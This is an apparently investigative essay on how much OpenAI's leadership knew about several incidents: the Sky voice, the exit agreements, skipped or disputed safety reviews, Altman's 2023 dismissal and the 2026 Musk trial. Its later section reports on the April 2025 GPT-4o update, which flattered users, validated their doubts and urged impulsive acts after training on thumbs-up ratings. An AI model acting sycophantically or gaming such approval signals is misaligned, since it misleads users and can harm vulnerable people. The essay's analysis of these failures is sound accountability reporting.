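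Mitch Glazier, who heads the Recording Industry Association of America, thought Johansson might have a strong case. He compared it to the singer Bette Midler's 1980s case against Ford, which hired an impersonator after Midler declined to perform in its advertisements. Midler won on appeal. The comparison is weaker if the Post's sources are right, because they describe an actress using her own voice. Humphrey expected that a jury would have to assess whether listeners could identify Sky as Johansson. OpenAI withdrew the voice before the dispute had gone beyond lawyers' letters, and some users disliked the decision. Ben Parry, a researcher quoted by Fortune (2024), objected to removing a voice because it "remotely resembles another person".

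### The exit agreements

In the second dispute, Altman did claim not to have known. OpenAI paid its employees largely in equity, or part-ownership of the company, which vests once they have worked long enough to earn it. Staff ordinarily regard vested equity as theirs, like salary already paid. On May 17, 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was making departing employees choose between their vested equity and the right to criticise the company.

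The agreement's non-disparagement clause barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. The agreement also barred them from acknowledging that it existed, according to Piper's report, as quoted by Futurism. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose vested equity probably worth millions of dollars. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said that he had signed only to keep his equity, while another, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused, according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024).

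Altman replied on X the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He acknowledged that earlier exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and said it should never have been in any document. He called it one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed running OpenAI, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

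Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier. He took the blame for how long it had lasted. If Kwon's timing was right, people at OpenAI knew of the problem some weeks before the press did. Altman did not say in his apology when he had found out. If he first learned of it from Piper's report, Kwon's team had known for about a month that the provision threatened former colleagues' savings without telling him.

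### Whose names were on the papers

On May 22 Vox published a second report by Piper, with documents that former employees had supplied. They bore several executives' signatures:

| Document | What it provided | Who signed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separation letter | A departing employee had to sign a release, giving up legal claims against OpenAI, within 60 days to keep vested equity. | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
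| Non-disclosure agreement | The employee accepted the restrictions, and got in return only the equity he or she had already earned. | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
| Incorporation documents of the company that held staff equity, April 10, 2023 | An employee who did not sign a release within 60 days lost vested equity. OpenAI could also reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero, and could choose who was allowed to sell. | Sam Altman, three times |

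The power to choose who could sell mattered because OpenAI was a private company. Staff could not sell their equity on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for employees to sell. When one former employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him in writing that he would be excluded from future tender offers. He would have kept equity he could not sell, and Altman's assurance that OpenAI had never clawed back equity would have remained literally true. Piper could not establish who had authorised the threat.

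OpenAI also pressed departing employees to sign quickly. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, although the underlying terms allowed 60. In the spring of 2024, a company representative refused one employee's request for an extra week to consult a lawyer. Another representative told an employee who wanted more time that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book".

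### The company's reply and reversal

Vox asked OpenAI how such clauses could have entered the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge. The company did not answer directly, but Kwon sent a statement apologising for the distress and promising to work harder to fix it. When Piper asked whether Altman's denial contradicted his signatures, OpenAI did not respond.

OpenAI gave way on almost all of the substance. It said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from the ones they had signed, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. It said it would contact those former employees, and repeated that it had never taken vested equity and never would. Piper thought this went much further than Altman's apology, but pointed out that OpenAI had still not promised to let everyone sell their equity regardless of what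 they had signed or said. A spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change.

All this took five days from the first report. The speed suggests that the terms were not hard to change once senior people wanted to, so it matters more when they found out.

### What a signature proves

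Altman's signatures prove that he authorised the April 2023 documents and could have read them, but not that he did read them or that he remembered the exit provision a year later. Chief executives sign long legal documents drafted by others, often relying on a summary. If the provision did date from 2019, a lawyer may have copied the old wording into the new documents without discussing it with anyone.

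That excuse is weaker here because the clause was not standard wording that a busy person could safely skip. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". The possibility appeared in several places in the incorporation documents. The equity was also most of what many employees worked for, at a company that depended on attracting researchers who could easily work elsewhere. Someone explaining the new equity arrangements to the chief executive would have had good reason to mention that staff could lose theirs.

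Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know, whereas Business Insider's *Silicon Valley doesn't seem to be buying Sam Altman's NDA pleas* (2024) said only that he "may have known". The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because a signature alone does not prove that the signer knew what the document said.

Whether Altman's signatures contradict him depends on what he meant by "this". He signed the papers that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity, but the letters that used that power as a threat went out under other executives' names. His signatures are consistent with his not knowing that staff were pressuring departing employees. They contradict a claim that he did not know the power existed, unless he signed without taking it in. Piper understood him to be making that second claim, and the rest of his post supports her reading, since he apologised for a provision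 that should never have been "in any documents or communication".

The documents are more awkward for Kwon than for Altman. The separation letter, which had Kwon's name on it, stated the threat in one plain sentence. The personnel department may have attached his signature to a standard form he rarely looked at. But Kwon took the blame for the delay in catching the provision, and in the parts of his message that Vox published, he did not explain his signature. Lightcap's name was on the restrictive agreement. At least three senior people below Altman had therefore put their names to these terms, and any of them could have told him.

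### Markov's declaration and the Musk trial

In April 2025, Todor Markov and 11 other former OpenAI employees tried to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In an attached declaration, Markov, a former researcher, called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied directly to employees about his knowledge of the exit agreements and his involvement in them, Fortune (2025) reported. According to Futurism, Markov described a staff meeting at which Altman denied knowing that the clause existed, shortly before Vox published the documents with Altman's signature.

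Markov's declaration is good evidence that Altman repeated the denial to his staff, but much weaker evidence that the denial was a lie, because Markov seems to have inferred that from the published documents. He had also gone to work for Anthropic, a competitor. The court rejected the brief on the grounds that it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions then before the judge.

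Altman was questioned about his honesty when he testified in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that on May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late. The suit was about OpenAI's shift toward profit, so the verdict neither clears nor implicates Altman over the exit agreements.

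### The two disputes against the five situations

| Situation | Sky | Exit agreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delegated | Fits the casting, if Murati had the authority that Jang described. Does not fit Altman's approaches to Johansson, which he made himself. | Plausible for the letters to individual employees, which other executives signed. Nobody has produced a written delegation. |
| Never told | Possible in 2023. Very hard to believe by the demonstration in May 2024. | Possible for the pressure on particular people. For the provision itself, Altman had the text in front of him in April 2023. |
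| Told something false | No sign of it. | No sign of it. Altman blamed himself and did not say that anyone had misled him. |
| Received it without taking it in | Little to go on, because no published record shows what reached him about the voice. | The most charitable reading of his three signatures. |
| Knew and later denied it | Does not apply to the likeness, because Altman denied intending it and did not deny knowing of it. | Markov's accusation. No published message from Altman at the time shows that he understood the clause. |

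Delegation is a good description of how OpenAI chose Sky, but a poor one of how it came to keep using the voice after September 2023. From then on, Altman knew that Johansson had turned the company down, which Jang's team may not have known, but the team knew Sky's voice far better than he did. Someone needed to combine what he and the team knew before the demonstration, and Altman was best placed to do it.

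On the exit agreements, Altman either didn't take in what he was signing or knew about the equity terms and denied it. Not taking them in would be careless, but not strange at a company growing that fast. Knowingly issuing a flat public denial would have been reckless, because former employees held papers that could embarrass him within days, though people do take such risks. An email from April 2023 in which Altman asked about the terms, or a lawyer's note of having explained them to him, would be strong evidence that he knew, but neither has come out.

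Altman conceded part of the point when he wrote that he should have known. By Thompson's standard, he more or less admitted negligence, so his ignorance would not excuse him even if his denial was entirely true.

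## Disputed safety reviews at OpenAI, 2022–2023, and the testimony of 2026

Former colleagues of Sam Altman say that, in the case of three OpenAI releases in 2022 and 2023, he knew about a product or the state of its safety review but told OpenAI's directors or its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, either nothing or something untrue. The disputes over Sky and the exit agreements were instead about how little Altman could have known.

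Much of the evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. The witnesses testified under oath, so their accounts are stronger evidence than a press statement. But Musk's lawyers chose their witnesses to support the argument that Altman could not be trusted. Most of the testimony also reached the public as short quotations in news stories.

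### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft jointly set up the Deployment Safety Board to review AI systems before release, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Microsoft was a key investor in OpenAI and used OpenAI's models in its own products, including the Bing search engine, so a review run by OpenAI alone could have missed a release that reached a great many people.

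The Deployment Safety Board was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. Witnesses and reporters often call both "the board", so the testimony is easy to misread.

The joint body presumably had members from both companies, but reports of Murati's testimony don't name any of them, and the lawyers who questioned Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, about the body didn't either. So it is unclear whether Altman was a member, which would affect how easily he could have been mistaken about what it had approved. It is also unclear who decided whether a particular model had to go before it, which was the central issue in the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo.

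### ChatGPT, November 2022

Helen Toner, who was an outside director of OpenAI when ChatGPT launched, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of the launch from Twitter. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked for comment on the interview.

Toner described it a little differently under oath in 2026. She said she first learned of the release when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew about it, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. Both versions could be true if different directors found out in different ways, and the news didn't come from Altman in either one. Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that "the entire board raised concern" about a launch without any communication to the board. Zilis has children with Musk, so she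 is hardly neutral, but she agrees on this with Toner, whose dispute with Altman is unrelated to Musk's.

"The entire board" cannot be literally right, because Altman, Greg Brockman and Sutskever were directors as well as senior staff and presumably knew what the company was about to release. The complaint seems to be that the insiders on the board did not tell the outsiders. As chief executive, Altman had the clearest duty to tell them, but Sutskever, who later accused him of habitual lying, could have done so too.

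Neither woman is reported to have said that ChatGPT skipped a safety review. The silence also has a fairly good innocent explanation. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview", and few people there expected it to become a sensation, so Altman may have thought it too small to mention to directors. That would clear him of hiding the launch, but he would still have underestimated its significance, as OpenAI's staff later did with the flattering update of April 2025. A chief executive who tells directors only about the launches he expects to be big will sometimes fail to tell them about the most important one.

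### GPT-4 in India, 2022

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, on Bing users in India without their knowledge. Madhyamam Online, following The New Yorker, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the Deployment Safety Board. The New Yorker's reporters drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, including memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic.

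Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors that Microsoft had run the test without approval, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* adds that he attended what was apparently a board meeting and did not share the information. It also reports that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations, though it is unclear whether this denial was specifically about the India story.

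If OpenAI did advise against the test, Microsoft bears most of the blame for running it, and somebody at OpenAI knew about the plan beforehand. The accounts do not establish whether that person was Altman, or when he found out, and he could have withheld the plan only if he knew about it. They do show that a warning OpenAI gave Microsoft did not reach the people who were supposed to oversee OpenAI.

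*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes another incident from the same winter, which is more damaging to Altman because his statement could be checked. He told the directors that the joint safety body had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. He may have confused pending approvals with a final one, which is easy to do when several related features are under review at once. But the mistake made OpenAI's review look more complete than it was and gave the directors no reason to look further.

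Both stories come mainly from journalists' reporting. At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked an expert witness about complaints that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 before any safety review, but his question is not evidence that this happened.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department, 2023

The most precise accusation concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. On May 6, 2026, jurors watched a recorded deposition in which Murati said Altman had told her the legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth. She answered "No," Peters (2026) reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*.

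Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021, and found what she called "misalignment" between the two men's accounts. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the Deployment Safety Board anyway.

So in Murati's version the review took place. Harsher versions came up at the trial. Molo asked his expert to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified that Altman had wrongly claimed to have the lawyers' permission to skip the review before the model's launch in India, according to SarkariForms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a copy of a Business Insider article. McCauley or the reporter seems to have conflated GPT-4 Turbo with the Bing test of the year before, though it is hard to tell who. Murati's version deserves the most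 weight because she had spoken to both Altman and Kwon.

Sutskever had made the same accusation in 2023, in a 52-page memo to OpenAI's independent directors. One section was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". But in a deposition on October 1, 2025, reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati and that he had not spoken to Kwon. He also said he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the Deployment Safety Board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had thought he knew at the time, he said, but his knowledge was secondhand.

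Sutskever's memo therefore repeats Murati's evidence and is not a second source for it. McCauley was one of the three directors who received the memo, so her knowledge may also have come from Murati. Three people made the accusation under oath or in writing, but apparently only one of them had first-hand knowledge. Kwon is the person who could confirm it independently, since he knows what he told Altman.

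As a witness, Murati has an interest in OpenAI looking bad, because she now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. But her doubts about Altman date back to at least 2023, when she told staff that she was not comfortable with him leading them to AGI, according to a report cited by Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*. Yet when the board dismissed Altman that November, Murati was the first to sign the employees' letter demanding his return. She testified that she feared the company would collapse without him, and that her issue with him was the chaos he created, not safety. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, thought that Murati's documents mostly confused her own story. They make her motives harder to judge, but they don't contradict what she said about Kwon.

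### Lie or misunderstanding

Altman could have misled Murati without meaning to. Kwon might have told him something conditional, for example that a faster version of an already reviewed model needed only a lighter check, and Altman might have shortened this to "legal says no review". This is a guess, but it gets some support from a list of complaints that Murati wrote on September 30, 2022, and apparently shared with Altman. According to Field, she objected that he would tell her a project or person was failing while also saying that he did not know what was going on and might be wrong. She asked him to come to her directly for information and to hold in-depth reviews until he understood the situation.

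An executive with that habit could easily garble a lawyer's advice. But Murati also testified that Altman said "one thing to one person and a completely different thing to another person", which sounds less like confusion. Harrison Dupré reported that she answered "Not always" when a lawyer asked whether she had found him candid by the fall of 2023.

Altman took the stand a few days after the jury saw Murati's deposition. Molo asked him about former colleagues' claims that he had deceived them. Altman replied that he did not know of the particular accusations and disputed them, according to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*. It seems odd to dispute accusations he did not know of, though he may have meant that nobody had put them to him at the time. He also testified that he typically told the truth but had occasionally lied, Daily Journal reported.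 His lawyers complained in a filing that Molo's attacks were unsubstantiated, according to Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court*. Choosing between a lie and a misunderstanding would require an account of what Kwon told Altman about GPT-4 Turbo, which none of this provides.

### Who decides that a model needs no review

Which it was hardly matters for the safety of the release. Before the Deployment Safety Board could review a model, someone had to decide that the model needed reviewing. According to Murati, the chief executive conveyed the decision about GPT-4 Turbo by telling her what the lawyers thought. If she had believed him, the model would have gone out without the review, and she would have thought the lawyers had approved. The reviewers could not have objected because nobody would have sent them anything, and the lawyers would have had no reason to object because they would not have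 known anyone was quoting them.

A sincere mistake would have looked the same as a deliberate lie to everyone below Altman. Murati found the discrepancy only because she asked Kwon. She was senior enough to question the company's top lawyer and apparently had some reason to doubt what she had heard. A product manager two or three levels down, with a launch date approaching, would probably have had neither the rank nor a reason to doubt, and would have welcomed the time saved.

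The India test exposed a similar weakness in safety review between companies. A joint review works only if both partners submit their releases to it, and Microsoft could release products to its own customers without doing so.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour, told the jury that a board cannot accept a chief executive falsely saying that no review is required, even if the model turns out to be safe. His opinion depended on Molo's version of the facts, including the doubtful claim that GPT-4 Turbo had skipped review. Still, his point about safety seems right, because when a model skips review and nothing bad happens, staff learn that they can do without it.

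Under OpenAI's December 2023 plan, its new Safety Advisory Group would send reports to leadership and the board at the same time, ETV Bharat reported. This would have made it much harder for Altman to get his statement about the three GPT-4 enhancements wrong, since the directors would have had the results themselves. The plan would not have helped Murati, who was told there would be no review.

### What the dismissal established

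On November 16, 2023, Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo signed a document removing Altman as chief executive. They said in a public statement that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. At the trial, Toner cited a pattern of behaviour involving honesty and candour, resistance to oversight, complaints from two members of Altman's inner team, and manipulation of board processes. McCauley said she had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

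This is serious evidence about Altman's candour. Four directors, one of whom worked beside him, had concluded that they could not rely on what he told them. But their loss of trust does not establish that any particular statement was false, and they seem to have done little to check the details.

Sutskever said in his deposition that he wrote the memo at the request of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, and sent it as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He did not show it to Altman, who he thought would make the discussions "disappear". Several passages concerned other executives, including Brad Lightcap and Diane Yoon, but it "didn't occur" to him to speak to them about the events. The memo suggested people the directors might want to interview, but he did not know whether anyone had interviewed them. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's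 inexperience.

The directors were not disinterested either. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and waiting for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly to Altman. Toner said that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Sutskever testified that he too had at one point supported removing her. The directors' accusations could still be true, but their grudges were a reason to check them, which Sutskever had not done.

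Altman returned within days, after more than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. The letter is weak evidence that he had been honest. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, testified that she signed it because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

### The law firm's review

A special committee of the board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after Altman's return, oversaw the work. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the earlier board, had concluded that his conduct did not mandate removal, and had not traced the dismissal to concerns about product safety.

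The investigation produced no written report, according to Tech Brew, citing The New Yorker. Outsiders therefore have to rely on OpenAI's summary of a review it commissioned, and cannot find out whether the lawyers asked Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo or what he answered. The published conclusion is little help in judging the individual episodes, because a law firm could decide that directors did not have to dismiss a chief executive who had misled them about a safety approval, and directors could lose trust in one who had never lied. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he had been too far removed from the process to judge its integrity.

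### The verdict

Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that nine jurors found for OpenAI in May 2026 only because Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing, and that they did not rule on the merits. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors never reached the separate question of whether Microsoft had aided the alleged wrongdoing, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk vowed to appeal.

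Even a ruling on the merits might not have settled what Altman told Murati about the lawyers, because Musk was suing over OpenAI's shift toward profit.

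## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users, April 2025

Murati and Altman disagreed over whether a model needed a safety review, but the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in late April 2025 did go through the company's usual checks. By the end of the first weekend, OpenAI realized that releasing it had been a mistake. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to put approval ahead of other goals sycophancy.

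OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a later New York Times investigation, describes the decision behind the update, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with OpenAI's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

### What changed in training

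Engineers made many candidate versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe, to improve its science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. The update also included better use of memory and more recent data. The most important change was probably a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

The user feedback signal was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

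A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on the user-approval signal, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. Once the approval signal counts for more than a third of the total, the flattering answer scores higher overall, and training pushes the model towards flattery even if nobody intends or notices it. OpenAI's accounts do not include the real weights.

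OpenAI also said that stored memories of a user made the flattery worse in some cases. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined the update after its release concluded that they had given too much weight to the exchanges that users liked.

### What each check found

OpenAI picked the few candidate versions that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. It tried those on some users, and one that staff called HH stood out.

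| Check | Result for HH | What the check could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, including those of behaviour | None of them tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Among the best of the candidates | Most concerned malicious users, though some covered subjects such as suicide and health |
| A/B test | Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily | Harm that builds up slowly, or that users enjoy |
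| Expert spot checks | Testers said it felt off | The testers had only their judgement to offer, and it did not block a launch |

OpenAI's failure to test the update for sycophancy is hard to excuse. Fortune pointed out that OpenAI's Model Spec, its guidelines for how its models should behave, already included a rule against flattering users or agreeing with them all the time. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of the release review.

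The A/B test was less independent as evidence for HH than it seemed, because OpenAI had relied partly on users' ratings both to train the model and to judge it. A model that had learned to please people would naturally do well on the test.

Daily return visits were also an ambiguous sign. In late 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not prove that ChatGPT harmed them, because unhappy people may use it more, but it was still a reason not to treat heavier use as proof of a better product.

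### The testers' objection

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the spot check. One member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep a conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI gave a milder account than the employees did. It wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Both accounts could be literally true if the testers wrote "tone" on a form and "sycophancy" on Slack. But a reader of OpenAI's account would think the testers were only vaguely uneasy, while the employees say the testers had correctly identified the fault before release. The employees' account seems more likely to be right, because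 several of them described the objection and its details match what users soon complained about. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in playing down the warning.

In its first account, published on April 29, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. It disclosed the testers' doubts three days later, in its second account. OpenAI had also taken a few days to add the most awkward fact after the Sky dispute.

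### Who made the decision

OpenAI put the trial users' approval ahead of the experts' objection, which it later called "the wrong call".

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. He had joined OpenAI in 2022 from consumer technology companies. In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Turley said this was controversial because researchers did not see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

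That makes Turley the most likely person to have made the decision, but this is an inference. Neither OpenAI nor the Times reporters named the person who gave final approval, and no source says whether Turley had read the Slack channel. The reporters could establish only that the decision followed the performance figures.

Willison (2025), a software developer, had found OpenAI's first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a system fails. Engineers often leave names out of these reports so that colleagues will speak frankly, which helps explain why OpenAI's account doesn't name who made the decision. Omitting names is a good way to find faults, but outsiders can't tell who weighed the testers' objection and rejected it.

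### Withdrawal, and what replaced it

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained right away. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier model while the ChatGPT teams met in an improvised war room. On Tuesday Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped to finish it for paying users later that day, Fortune reported.

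HH was therefore available to the public for about five days at most. OpenAI replaced it with a late-March version that staff called GG, which also flattered users. *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025), published two days before HH's rollout began, reported that users had been complaining about ChatGPT's fawning since an update on March 27. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI told the public that users now had a version "with more balanced responses". This was true compared with HH, but it would have led few readers to suspect that the problem had started earlier.

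The return to GG may have mattered more than the launch of HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. They report that ChatGPT remained too agreeable with some users throughout the spring and summer, and HH was available too briefly to explain most of that. Their reporting does not show which version each person was using, or how many would have had a crisis anyway.

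### What Altman knew

In March 2025, before HH was finished, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a series of strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon said this put the new behaviour "on our radar". No source covers what the lieutenants found, or whether anyone connected the emails with the update that Turley's teams were preparing.

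Altman also knew about the launch and that the update changed ChatGPT's personality. On April 25 he wrote on X, "We updated GPT-4o today!" and said the company had improved "both intelligence and personality". OpenAI later said it had not proactively announced the update, presumably meaning that it had made no formal announcement.

No source says that anyone told him about Model Behavior's objection, that he saw the trial results, or that he approved the launch. His cheerful post would fit either a chief executive who had heard only the good results or one who had heard the doubts and thought them unimportant.

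The published evidence of what Altman knew is stronger for the days after the launch than for the launch itself. On the Sunday, he acknowledged that recent updates had made ChatGPT's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Al-Sibai, in *Sam Altman Admits That New OpenAI Updates Made ChatGPT’s Personality Insufferable*. Because he referred to more than one update, he seems to have known, a day before the rollback began, that the trouble went back further than HH. No source says whether he chose GG as the replacement.

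In a post quoted by The Decoder, Sam Altman later wrote, "We missed the mark." In an August 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he called the sycophancy the worst thing OpenAI had done in ChatGPT. He said it had been on the company's list of risks, but staff had spent more time on dangers such as bioweapons. He did not say in any of these statements that his staff had kept information from him.

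### The promised changes

OpenAI made several promises in its second account:

- It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and treat faults such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block one.
- It would block a launch on the strength of human judgement even when the A/B test looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release review and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model early.
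- It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

The second promise directly addresses the April mistake. But OpenAI did not say who would approve a model's behaviour, or whether a dispute between the testers and the product team would go to anyone above them. The person who favoured the user data in April could therefore have been the one to decide again the next time, though under a stricter rule.

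OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default in August 2025 and cut the share of sycophantic responses from 14.5% to under 6%, VentureBeat reported. In October, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. These results suggest that OpenAI was now measuring sycophancy and training its models to avoid it. They don't show whether testers could stop a launch, and no public account describes an update that OpenAI held back because of the model's personality.

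Commercial pressure had meanwhile grown. Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they had lost a friend. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. In early December Altman called a "code red" over competition from Google and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). Those signals included the one-click feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

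OpenAI had never said it would stop training on feedback, so the instruction did not break a promise. Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now get the benefits. But the instruction made the promise about human judgement more important, because testers would again have to argue against figures that the chief executive had asked for.

In a 2026 interview, transcribed in Sozai's *Sam Altman’s Vision For the Future!*, Altman acknowledged that setting ChatGPT's personality has probably had more impact on the world than anything else OpenAI does. He said the whole field has historically treated it with less rigour than the risk of someone making a new pathogen. He had asked a few people he considered wise, including clinical psychologists, to write instructions for how ChatGPT should behave. He did not say who would decide if their instructions conflicted with the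 usage figures.

### Could he have reviewed it?

No chief executive can check every adjustment to a model. Altman said in the August interview that one researcher can make a small tweak to the way ChatGPT talks to everybody, which he described as an enormous amount of power for one person. A month later he told Tucker Carlson that he lost sleep over "very small decisions" about model behaviour that probably affected hundreds of millions of people, Fortune (2025) reported.

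The defence is reasonable for the adjustments but weak for the finished updates, because those happen only every two or three months and a chief executive has time to ask about them. ChatGPT has so many users that a harm affecting a tiny share of them still affects a great many people. When OpenAI later analysed a sample of conversations, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people by then. That figure shows how many vulnerable people a change to ChatGPT's personality could reach, though it does not measure harm done by ChatGPT.

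Altman also involved himself in such details, and by December he was telling staff which kind of training data to use more of. In April, the Model Behavior team could have told him in one sentence what the test results could not show. Waiting a week would probably have done OpenAI little harm, since ChatGPT already had a working model. Judging by his December memo, he might still have sided with the user data, but he would have made the decision himself, knowing that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone was against it.

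## Chatbot rules at Meta and xAI, 2025–2026

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, both have a reputation for getting involved in the details of their products. Neither could easily claim, as Jang did on Altman's behalf over the casting of Sky, that he was away and had left the matter to others. Yet when their companies' chatbots caused scandals in 2025 and 2026, Meta called a written rule an error, xAI twice blamed a single employee, and Musk said he knew of no images of one particular kind.

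### Meta's content standards

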